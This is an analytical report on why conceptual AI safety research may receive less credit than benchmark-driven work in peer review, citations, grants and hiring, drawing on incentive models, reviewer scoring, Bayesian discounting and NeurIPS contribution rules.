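# How AI safety research is assessed and credited relative to capability research

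## What is compared, and how research is judged

AI safety research mainly aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm may come from misalignment (a system pursues goals its makers did not intend), misuse, or a loss of human control over a system. Capability research aims to make AI systems perform more tasks, or perform them better or more cheaply. Both kinds of researchers submit papers to the same conferences and apply for many of the same grants and jobs. Some safety researchers think that work consisting of arguments, definitions and threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about) does badly in this competition because nobody can score it on a test. An obvious reply is that it does badly because it is hard to check and often wrong.

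### Aim and method

The complaint mixes a difference in aim, between safety and capability research, with a difference in method, between conceptual and benchmark-driven research. Benchmark-driven work rests mainly on a score on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and researchers usually compare that score with earlier ones. Conceptual work, which includes philosophy, produces an argument, a definition, a threat model or a framework. Qualitative work also yields no score, but it has data from interviews, observation, documents or case studies. A reviewer of an interview study can ask how the researchers chose whom to interview, while a reviewer of a pure argument can only examine the argument.

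Both safety and capability papers can propose ideas or measure performance, as these four show. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who might then supervise answers that no human could check alone. It includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, but its main contribution is the proposal. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of moral scenarios and measures how often language models judge them as people do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) counts how many of 164 programming problems a model could solve. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a design for machines that learn to predict and plan, and reports no experiments.

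| | Conceptual or theoretical | Benchmark-driven |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Irving and colleagues, *AI safety via debate* | Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* |
| **Capability** | LeCun, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* | Chen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 2,182 safety papers accepted by ten large conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 94% relied on automated metrics. A language model classified the papers, and "automated metrics" includes more than benchmarks. The sample also contains only accepted papers, so it cannot show how much conceptual work reviewers rejected or never saw. Theory has a recognised place in capability research. NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, instructs reviewers not to penalise theory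 papers for lacking experiments.

The ways of judging safety and capability research overlap. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge "number go up" work by a clear metric. Ordinary empirical science also requires judgement about whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can correct that judgement. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, because there is no answer to check against later. Carlsmith finds all three kinds in alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act as intended. Reducing how often a model flatters its user is a "number go up" task, while proposals such as debate began as conceptual research. He also notes that a question can change category. As AI systems improved,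 for example, researchers became able to test some older hypotheses about deceptive AI that they could previously only discuss.

Aims can also be hard to separate. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out that a method that improves a safety score often improves general ability as well. For example, making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate, which any developer wants. The paper recommends that researchers measure each method's effect on a safety metric and a general one, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet, and show that safety improved relative to general ability. This test suits benchmark-driven work, but a paper that trains no model has neither number to report, so readers have to infer its aim from the text.

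*Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) divided the field in two, and readers of the Alignment Forum, an online forum for safety research, questioned the division. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work, asked where software experiments outside mainstream machine learning would belong. He suggested a grid with "whiteboards vs. code" on one axis and familiar versus novel kinds of AI on the other. Steven Byrnes wondered whether the real divide was between people who write openly about superintelligence and people who write about existing algorithms. If Byrnes is even partly right, a reviewer may object to a paper's subject but not its method.

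Isolating the effect of method requires comparing conceptual safety papers with benchmark-driven safety papers, ideally on similar subjects. Conceptual safety papers and benchmark-driven capability papers differ in both aim and method, so either difference could explain why one group fares better.

### Reviewers, citations, grants and jobs

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The 2026 timetable of the International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2026), is typical. Authors had to submit by 28 January. Reviewers, who are themselves researchers, bid for papers they felt able to judge, received their assignments and had four weeks to write reports. Authors could reply in writing, and the reviewers then conferred with an area chair, the researcher who oversees a paper's review. Decisions were due on 30 April, three months after submission. At NeurIPS, authors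 must remove their names from the paper and keep the main text to nine pages. Organisers may reject a paper that breaks these rules without review, known as a desk rejection.

ICML reviewers give marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. None of the four qualities requires a benchmark, and for soundness a reviewer may accept either theoretical analysis or experimental results as support. The descriptions of the overall marks put more emphasis on experiments. "Limited evaluation" is the only example given of a weakness that limits a paper to a weak accept, and "weak evaluation" is among the grounds for rejection. In machine learning "evaluation" usually means experiments, though a generous reviewer could read the word more broadly. ICML has a separate form for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting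 a method or experiment, and NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets.

After publication, citations become the usual measure. A citation count records how many later works refer to a paper, but not whether they build on it, use it as a standard test, or dispute it. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, condenses a career into one number. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 12, 4, 3 and 0 citations has an h-index of 3, while someone who wrote a single paper with a thousand citations has an h-index of 1, so the measure favours steady output over one influential argument. Both measures also depend on the size of the field, since a small community has few people to cite a paper, and on which documents a database covers, since curated databases generally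 leave out forum posts.

Grant panels judge research before it is done. At a typical public agency, several specialists score each proposal on the importance of the question, the soundness of the plan and the applicants' ability to carry it out. The panel then meets to compare scores and rank the proposals, and officials fund the best-ranked ones as far as the budget allows. Because there are no results to inspect, panel members rely on pilot data and past publications, so conference reviewers' earlier decisions can also affect who gets funded. Private foundations often let a few staff members choose instead of a panel. This matters in AI safety because, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research and most organisations in the field turn to private donors.

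Employers judge candidates by their publications, perhaps some code, letters from people who know them, and later an interview or a trial task. Someone sifting hundreds of applications has little time to read papers, so they rely on the name of a well-known conference as a sign of quality. Workshops, the smaller and less selective meetings often held alongside a conference, carry less weight. The managing editors of the new Alignment Journal write that workshops "do not provide formal publications for career progression". Knowing a candidate personally can take the place of a publication record. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that a candidate he already knew was much easier to assess than a stranger.

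### Conferences and forums

Conferences displaced journals in machine learning largely because they are faster. The Alignment Journal's editors explain that a fixed yearly deadline pushes authors and reviewers to finish, and that a conference can draw reviewers from the people who submit papers, whereas a journal editor has to recruit them for each manuscript. The editors also say that conference reviewers are rushed, weakly motivated and drawn from a restricted pool. Even conferences are now too slow to be a source of news. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. Authors post early versions, called preprints, on public archives, and a conference mostly adds confirmation that reviewers approved the paper.

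Much conceptual safety work has no such certificate, because its authors published it on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community, or on the more selective Alignment Forum, which opened in a trial version in July 2018. In a statement preserved in a wiki entry (Pablo, 2022), the forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum promised "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Posts appear at once, and readers' votes and public comments partly replace formal review, but no editor makes sure that somebody competent has read each post.

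Accounts differ on whether authors chose the forums or had nowhere else to publish. adamShimi wrote that, as far as he knew, machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research. He quoted Ryan Carey, who was more optimistic about how reviewers treated safety papers in general but conceded that work like *AI safety via debate* was very hard to publish. Safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reasons other than rejection for avoiding the usual venues. According to Transformer's summary of his 2023 post, they said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Short forecasts also play a part, because a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years may see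 little point in spending months on writing and revision.

Both accounts are testimony, and they may describe different people. An author who never submits because they expect a rejection would fit either account. That author looks the same in the conference's records as one who never cared to publish there.

### Three gaps

Conference programmes contain little conceptual safety work, but this alone does not show that reviewers are biased against it. Showing bias takes two further steps, from a representation gap to a success gap, and from there to an unjustified gap. A *representation gap* exists when a kind of work makes up a small share of publications, funding or hires. A *success gap* exists when it is accepted less often per submission or application. An *unjustified gap* exists when it is accepted less often than other work of equal value.

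Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 40 are conceptual safety papers and 960 are benchmark-driven. Reviewers accept a quarter of each kind, or 10 and 240. Conceptual safety papers fill only 4% of the programme, which is a representation gap, but there is no success gap because both kinds of paper had the same chance of acceptance.

The next year the same numbers of papers arrive, but reviewers accept only 4 of the 40 conceptual papers (10%) and again 240 of the other 960 (25%), so there is now a success gap. If a judge who knew the true worth of every paper would have picked the same 244, the conceptual papers were weaker that year and the gap is deserved. If the judge would have found 10 of the 40 conceptual papers as good as the accepted benchmark papers, reviewers rejected 6 that they should have accepted, and the gap is unjustified.

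The link between the programme and the success rates is simple arithmetic:

share of programme = share of submissions × (success rate of that kind ÷ overall success rate)

In the first year this gives 4% × (25% ÷ 25%) = 4%. In the second it gives 4% × (10% ÷ 24.4%), or about 1.6%. A small share of the programme can therefore result from few submissions, a low success rate, or both, and a count of published papers doesn't show which. Rejections are harder to count than acceptances. ICML, for example, publishes reviews of accepted papers, but publishes reviews of rejected papers only if their authors agree.

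Equal success rates would not show that reviewers are fair either, because authors who expect a cold reception may submit only their best work. If 20 of the 40 conceptual papers in the first year had deserved acceptance, but only the 240 accepted benchmark papers had, reviewers would have rejected 10 good conceptual papers even though both success rates were 25%. The unjustified gap is the one that matters for fairness, but it is the hardest to measure because no one knows the true worth of every paper. Researchers have to use stand-ins such as later citations or a second panel's opinion, which may share the same bias.

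### The two claims

One claim is that standard criteria undervalue conceptual safety work because reviewers ask for irrelevant experiments or lack the background to follow the argument. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, attribute some of the gaps in peer review for alignment to a lack of suitable reviewers for some kinds of work. adamShimi adds that applied work has an advantage even before review, because it uses skills that universities teach and students want to learn.

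The opposing claim is that reviewers and funders are right to discount this work. Carlsmith thinks conceptual research is needed but calls the human record of evaluating it "pretty weak", pointing to persistent disagreements in philosophy, politics and forecasting. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research involves many tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They are worried about research that AI agents might produce, but such tasks are hard to judge whoever does them. If readers cannot tell sound arguments from persuasive but mistaken ones, they can reasonably give less weight to both.

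However, the premise that people judge conceptual work badly supports both claims, because poor judges reject good papers as well as accept bad ones. If papers are hard to check, readers should be less confident about any single paper, but that does not by itself show that the average paper is worth less. Showing that conceptual work is often wrong requires separate evidence of how such arguments have turned out.

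Editors who favour conceptual work accept part of the case for discounting it. The Alignment Journal asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, and wants conceptual arguments to be "precise enough to be wrong". It declines benchmark papers without review, along with position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A reader of the journal's first announcement asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, and acknowledged that reviewers would find such work especially hard to judge. The reply was that the scope was still undecided and that a list of exemplary papers would help.

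The two claims imply different outcomes for rejected papers. If standard criteria undervalue conceptual safety work, rejected conceptual papers should later prove more useful than benchmark-driven papers that received the same scores. If reviewers are right to discount such work, the conceptual papers should prove no more useful.

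## Theoretical reasons why hard-to-check work might receive less credit

Economists, philosophers and safety researchers have offered several explanations for why hard-to-check work could receive less credit than it deserves. Some concern what researchers choose to do before they submit anything, and others concern how reviewers and funders treat submissions. These two kinds of effect show up differently in the records. One explanation also implies that honest and sensible reviewers would accept conceptual work less often than other work, even if it were just as good.

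### When only one task is measured

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one. Its running example is schoolteachers. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills the tests cover. Older models had a single task, so a bonus could change only how hard people worked. With two tasks, a bonus also changes how people divide their time.

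In the model, the worker puts effort *t*₁ into the measured task and *t*₂ into the unmeasured one. The employer sees only a noisy signal of the first, *x* = *t*₁ + error, and pays a wage of α*x* + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the reward per unit of measured performance. The worker bears a personal cost C(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the employer gains a benefit B(*t*₁, *t*₂) that it may never observe directly. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra cost equals the extra pay, which is α for the measured task and zero for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so someone on a fixed salary still does some of both.

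If the tasks compete for the same time and energy, raising α draws effort away from the unmeasured task. The employer cannot reward that task, so the only way to protect it is to lower α. The best reward for measured work is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + *r*σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the amounts by which effort on each task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

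Suppose C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5, B₁ = 1 and the measure is perfectly accurate (σ² = 0). If extra effort on the unmeasured task is worthless, the best reward is 1, the full value of measured effort. If extra effort is equally valuable on both tasks, the best reward falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it is twice as valuable on the unmeasured task, the best reward is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the employer should pay nothing extra for the measured work, even though it wants that work and can measure it perfectly.

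The effect is starkest when an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. Suppose a doctoral student is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed stipend, and splits them evenly between running experiments and working out whether the experiments bear on the question. Suppose also that the value of a week is the hours spent on one activity multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so that neither is any use alone. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the department then adds a small bonus for experimental output, an hour of experiments earns more than an hour of thinking, and the student moves every hour into experiments. The value of the week falls to zero, even if the student now works 50 hours (50 × 0 = 0). Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this for a building contractor. When an unmeasured quality is essential to the job, the best contract within their model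 pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

In machine learning, benchmark scores and numbers of conference papers are much easier to measure than the soundness of the underlying argument. However, no single employer sets the reward for measurable results in research. Conferences, funders and hiring committees each give credit separately, so none of them can lower the total reward on its own. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to the other. A research institute that pays theorists a secure salary comes close to this arrangement, but it would protect their work only as long as they do not have to compete for their next job on the number of papers they have published.

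Whether the model explains a shortage of conceptual work depends on the sign of C₁₂. Running experiments may make it easier to think clearly about threat models, in which case C₁₂ is negative and rewarding experiments would also produce more conceptual work. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from business. For instance, electronics firms more often used their own sales staff instead of outside agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. This evidence doesn't show whether running experiments makes conceptual work easier or harder for researchers.

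### Several criteria in one score

*Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) describes a problem that arises after submission, when journals and funders ask reviewers to assess several unlike qualities, such as novelty, significance and soundness of method, and then give one verdict. Sociologists call the conversion of different qualities into a single number commensuration. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, asked reviewers to score five criteria separately and then give an overall score from 1 to 9, weighing the criteria "as they see fit". ICML reviewers likewise rate four qualities before giving an overall recommendation.

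Suppose two reviewers agree on every mark for two papers, but one weights rigour at 0.7 and significance at 0.3, while the other reverses the weights.

| | Rigour | Significance | Score at 0.7/0.3 | Score at 0.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Paper B | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The first reviewer gives paper A a score of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, and the other scores follow in the same way. The two papers tie when rigour has a weight of 0.6. If most reviewers in a community give rigour more weight than that, the community will keep choosing papers like A, perhaps a careful measurement on a narrow question, over papers like B, perhaps a far-reaching argument with some gaps. This can happen even if no reviewer misreads a paper or dislikes its subject.

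Unequal weights are not necessarily biased. Lee considers reviewers who depart from an impartial weighting, for example out of personal taste or prejudice, but she is mainly interested in weightings that, combined across many reviewers, fail to serve the aims of science. Whether a weighting fails depends on what those aims are. A conference that wants a dependable record could defend a weight of 0.7 for rigour, while one that wants early warning of new dangers could defend 0.3. On grants, Lee argues that innovation counts for too little, and cites an analysis of 32,546 applications in which a point for the soundness of the approach moved the overall score nearly five times as much as a point for innovation. On journals, she makes the opposite complaint, that they prefer striking new effects to replications and null results. She lists as one remedy the journals PLOS ONE and PeerJ, which ask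 reviewers to judge only technical soundness. That rule gives rigour a weight of 1, so paper B loses by 4 to 2.

The marks themselves can also be wrong. A reviewer who treats a missing experiment as missing rigour may give paper B a 2 for rigour when its argument deserves more. Lee reports that reviewers of ambitious proposals tend to associate innovation with risky methods, so a high mark for innovation can lower the mark for methods. She suggests that organisers tell reviewers how to weigh the criteria, or that editors reserve some places for papers that excel on a neglected criterion. New weights would do little for a conceptual paper whose rigour mark was already too low.

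### How far to trust a favourable review

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect less accurate judgements of conceptual work, which by his definition can rely on neither experiments nor formal methods such as checking a proof. He credits the success of the natural sciences to both, with experiments continuing to test an idea after somebody has proposed it. Fields with less of either seem weaker to him. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, some disputes in theoretical physics involve no testable predictions, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

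Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Mathematical safety work is a mixed case. Carlsmith counts a 2016 attempt by Garrabrant and colleagues to formalise logical uncertainty as conceptual. Logical uncertainty concerns how confident to be in mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or disproved. A referee can check the theorems in such a paper, but no proof can establish whether its definitions capture anything that matters for a real AI system.

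He concedes that philosophers often agree on which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers, and a conference only needs to know which papers are good. He still sees the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism. He is writing about how people could evaluate safety research done by AI systems, so applying his argument to peer review extends it. He also doesn't estimate how often human judges are wrong.

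An invented example illustrates the effect of lower accuracy. Reviewers can check 1,000 papers and cannot check another 1,000, and each pool contains 200 valuable papers. They judge correctly 90% of the time in the first pool and 60% in the second. Within each pool, they are equally accurate about valuable papers and the rest.

| | Checkable | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable, favourable review | 180 | 120 |
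| Not valuable, favourable review | 80 | 320 |
| Valuable, unfavourable review | 20 | 80 |
| Not valuable, unfavourable review | 720 | 480 |
| Share valuable after a favourable review | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 120 ÷ 440 = 27% |
| Share valuable after an unfavourable review | 20 ÷ 740 = 3% | 80 ÷ 560 = 14% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the share of valuable papers and *a* is the reviewers' accuracy, then

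P(valuable, given a favourable review) = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

This gives 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08) = 69% for checkable papers and 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.32) = 27% for the others. Both pools are equally good by assumption, so the whole difference comes from the reviewers' accuracy.

Now suppose the conference has 260 places. The organisers would get 180 valuable papers if they filled them with well-reviewed checkable papers, but only about 71 if they chose well-reviewed papers from the other pool. Preferring checkable papers is therefore rational, but it excludes all 200 valuable papers that are hard to check, including 120 that reviewers liked. The gap would be unjustified even though the organisers made the best use of what they knew.

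If a valuable conceptual paper is worth more than about 2.5 times as much as a valuable checkable one (69 ÷ 27), the organisers do better to take the conceptual papers instead. People who think that a sound threat model could prevent a catastrophe will easily assume a larger ratio, unlike people who think most of the safety benefit comes from benchmark results.

More reviews would also help, but hard-to-check papers would need many of them. A single favourable review of a checkable paper multiplies the odds that it is valuable by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, while a favourable review of a hard-to-check paper multiplies them by only 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A hard-to-check paper would need six favourable reviews in a row to pass the 69% probability of being valuable that a checkable paper reaches with one. This assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement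 of many alignment tasks is systematically flawed, and six reviewers who make the same mistakes add little to one. They count choosing which research directions to fund among these tasks, so a funder who overrules the reviewers may do no better.

### Risk and reputation

Theoretical computer scientists have complained of a similar neglect in their field. In *Neglecting Conceptual Research*, the economist Hanson discusses a statement by Scott Aaronson and colleagues, who worried that reviewers gave most of the weight to technical difficulty and little to conceptual contributions. By a conceptual contribution they meant an idea that is quick to explain and changes how people see a subject. Such ideas tend to seem obvious once readers understand them. They advise asking readers whether the idea was obvious before they read the paper. One commenter on the complaint described a paper that reviewers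 repeatedly rejected because its method was "very simple", although a more complicated paper with a much worse result had been published a few years earlier.

Hanson argues that academia mainly certifies people as impressive, and that intellectual progress is a side effect. A reviewer who approves a difficult proof shows that they could follow it, while one who approves a simple idea risks looking unimpressive. Hanson adds that certifiers dislike risk, so they prefer work that is surely above some minimum to work that may be either excellent or worthless. For example, a committee that mostly fears embarrassment will choose a paper certain to have a value of 5 over one with an even chance of 0 or 14, even though the second is worth 7 on average.

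This account is harsher than the discounting calculation, because reviewers who want to look clever would penalise conceptual work even when they judged it accurately. Aaronson's case also differs from AI safety, because the neglected papers in theoretical computer science had proofs, often easy ones. Reviewers could see that those papers were correct and were unsure only how much they mattered, whereas a safety argument can leave them unsure of both. The mathematician Gil Kalai disputed the complaint itself, saying that papers with conceptual breakthroughs were usually very good technically as well, though neither side counted papers. If Kalai is right, a demand for technical quality would exclude few breakthroughs.

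Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, compare grant panels with reviewers of finished work. They measure a study's value by how much it changes people's beliefs. In their example, an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars, and 70% of scientists in the field are almost certain there is none while 30% are equally certain there is. Changing a scientist's mind is worth 1, and confirming their belief is worth 0. An investigator who expects to find life predicts that the published result will convert 70% of her peers, so she values the experiment at 0.7. A grant panel whose members care only about what they themselves will learn values it at 0, because every member expects to be proved right. If the members care about changing other people's minds, they value it on average at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

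An investigator with an unusual belief can thus expect a more favorable review of her finished work than of her proposal. Safety researchers who hold minority views about the dangers of AI are in a similar position. In the model, however, everyone agrees on what each possible result would mean. An experiment on Mars would persuade the side that turned out to be wrong, but a finished philosophical argument may persuade neither side, in which case its author gains less by waiting to be reviewed until the work is complete.

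### Which problems researchers take on

Reviewers cannot credit work that nobody attempts. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while the problem remained unsolved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they might allow the release anyway. Dai adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss the problems that leaders overlook. A follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), gives examples, including the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

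Wei Dai argues that solving legible problems may even do harm, because it brings forward the day when companies release very powerful systems and leaves less time for the illegible problems. A commenter objected that decision-makers do not hold back for legible problems either, and pointed to a $200 million Pentagon contract with xAI, announced about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal as "MechaHitler". The objection affects Dai's advice about priorities more than his claim that illegible problems are neglected, which could be true whether or not leaders ever hold back. The commenter also questioned the claim about neglect, suggesting that more legible problems may tend to be more important, and that many items on a list of neglected problems may be there "for good reason".

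In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher Wentworth (2024) accuses most of the field of working on what is easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, produces some small but tangible results, and carries on. Funders can see that Bob is making progress, but they cannot easily tell whether it matters.

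Renewing grants only for researchers who have results to show can change the make-up of a field within a few years. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have results and keep their funding. After two years, 4 people remain on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one, even though no funder compared the importance of the two. Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, in which newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, switch to something easier and justify the switch afterwards.

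He acknowledges that he takes the field's preference for easy problems as given, and that under his selection model the easy problems could still be the right ones. A later reviewer of the post on the same site replied that much of what he condemns is correctly prioritising problems by tractability. If solving the hard problem is worth 10, and solving the easy one is worth 1 and has a 50% chance of success, the hard problem is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds 5%. Few people could say with confidence whether a problem that nobody has made progress on has a 2% or a 10% chance of being solved.

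Wentworth's distinction between hard and easy problems also differs from the distinction between conceptual and benchmark-driven work. Debate, his example of the easy option, began as a conceptual proposal, so counting conceptual papers would not settle whether he is right about the field.

### The case for experiments

Defenders of empirical work can reply that their methods expose mistakes. Another group can test a wrong hypothesis by rerunning the experiment and varying the conditions, whereas a wrong argument can last as long as readers find it persuasive. Suppose two literatures of equal size, one of experiments and one of arguments, each start with 100 false claims. If each round of new experiments exposes half of the false claims that remain, about 12 survive three rounds. If each round of debate exposes only a tenth, about 73 survive. A reader would then have good reason to trust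 the average published argument less than the average published experiment.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post sceptical of attempts to solve alignment through mathematical proofs, says that basically all progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, came from experiment and intuition. It expects the same of alignment. Capability researchers, however, could usually measure whether a trick had worked. According to Bowkis and colleagues, safety researchers cannot put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to measure proxies such as honesty. Somebody must then argue that the proxy represents the property that matters, and an experiment on the proxy alone cannot correct a mistake in that argument.

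*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* warns against overstating the difference between safety and other subjects. Researchers elsewhere also struggle to verify the value of their work and depend on conceptual breakthroughs, though the post accepts that these difficulties may be more extreme in AI safety. Carlsmith wants experiments to improve how people judge arguments. He suggests, for example, planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether help from AI systems makes those people better judges. Running the same experiment on working reviewers, without the AI systems, would give a measured figure to replace the invented 60%.

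### What data could confirm or refute

The multitask model describes how researchers divide their effort, so any effect should show up in what they submit, and acceptance rates might not change at all. When a university or funder rewards paper counts or benchmark results more heavily, researchers who do both kinds of work should shift their time towards the rewarded kind, and those with secure salaries should shift less. If conceptual output rose together with the rewards for experiments, the two kinds of work would be complements, and the model could not explain a shortage of conceptual work.

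Commensuration bias should appear when reviewers combine their marks on separate criteria into an overall recommendation. Conceptual papers would have high marks for significance and lower ones for soundness, and soundness would count for more in the recommendation. A conference could test this by asking a random half of its reviewers to give significance more weight and comparing how the two halves rank the same papers. If conceptual papers had low marks on every criterion, changing the weights could not help them.

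The discounting argument implies that reviewers disagree more about conceptual papers than about checkable ones. With the invented figures, two independent reviewers would give the same verdict on 82% of checkable papers (0.9² + 0.1²) but on only 52% of conceptual ones (0.6² + 0.4²), close to the 50% expected by chance. Similar rates of agreement on both kinds of paper would count against the argument, unless reviewers of conceptual work share the same mistakes. Hanson's account implies that complicated papers do better than simple ones with equally strong results. Gross and Bergstrom's model implies that unorthodox ideas should do better with judges who see finished work than with grant panels.

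In the discounting figures, 14% of the hard-to-check papers with unfavourable reviews were valuable, compared with 3% of the checkable ones, even though the reviewers were honest and the two pools were equally good. Evidence that rejected conceptual papers later did well would therefore not show that the discount was a mistake. A test of the discount should also compare conceptual and checkable papers with equally favourable reviews. If the discount is right, the conceptual papers should prove valuable less often. If standard criteria undervalue them, they should prove valuable at least as often as the checkable ones.

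If the shortage comes from researchers' choice of problems, it should already exist in grant applications and first projects, before any reviewer is involved. One could survey researchers on which problems matter most and compare their answers with what they work on. Following newcomers for several years could show whether those who began on the problems they rated hardest left or changed direction more often, as Wentworth's selection model implies. His psychological account is much harder to test, because he expects people who avoid hard problems to find a new justification whenever someone refutes the last one.

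## Conference and archive rules, and the acceptance rates they report

Written rules show what kinds of work a conference will consider and what support its organisers want reviewers to look for, but not how reviewers apply them. For 2026, NeurIPS divided its main track into five contribution types and told reviewers how to judge each one, so readers can check how reviewers are supposed to judge a conceptual safety paper.

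### The five contribution types at NeurIPS

Authors choose a type when they submit, and neither they nor the reviewers can change it later. Reviewers use the same form for all five types but interpret its criteria differently for each. NeurIPS (2026) said it expected most papers to fall under General. The table summarizes the reviewing guidelines but omits clarity, which varies least between types.

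| Type | Quality | Significance | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Sound claims, supported for example by theory or experiments | Other people are likely to use the results or build on them | New insights, tasks, framings, metrics or methods |
| Theory | Correct proofs and suitable assumptions, with no need for experiments | A rigorous new framework or definition, or progress on a known problem | A new proof technique, mix of tools or way to define a problem |
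| Use-Inspired | A real need of users outside the conference, and a design that fits it | Value for that use and for machine learning more widely | A new combination of methods, or a new framing of a familiar problem |
| Concept & Feasibility | Rigorous support from empirical, analytical and conceptual arguments in some combination | High bar: could change the field's methods or understanding | High bar: highly novel ideas |
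| Negative Results | A deeper analysis, through proofs or through conjecture and careful experiments | High bar: changes how researchers approach an important question | High bar: contradicts a popular belief |

Theory papers have the clearest protection. They need no experiments, and they may propose an algorithm that does not beat existing ones. A good definition can count as significant in itself because it gives researchers what NeurIPS calls "a new vocabulary" for emerging problems. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, could benefit from these rules when it produces theorems. But reviewers must also decide whether a paper's assumptions are appropriate, partly by the norms of the existing literature, and a field with few published papers has fewer such norms to appeal to.

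Concept & Feasibility comes closest to conceptual research. Its papers may present ideas too large for one paper to validate, and conceptual arguments count as support. However, the guidelines are written as if such a paper will contain evaluations. Reviewers are told that the paper's promise should go well beyond "the specific evaluations included in the submission", and that authors should choose those evaluations to indicate the idea's wider importance.

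Both examples that NeurIPS gives for this type are methods with experiments. *Capsule networks* (2017) introduced a new design for neural networks and tested it on images of handwritten digits. *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2013) introduced a faster way to fit statistical models to large datasets and showed that analysing more data improved performance. *AI safety via debate*, a large proposal with a small experiment, would suit the type well. A threat model supported only by argument resembles neither example, although the wording does not exclude it.

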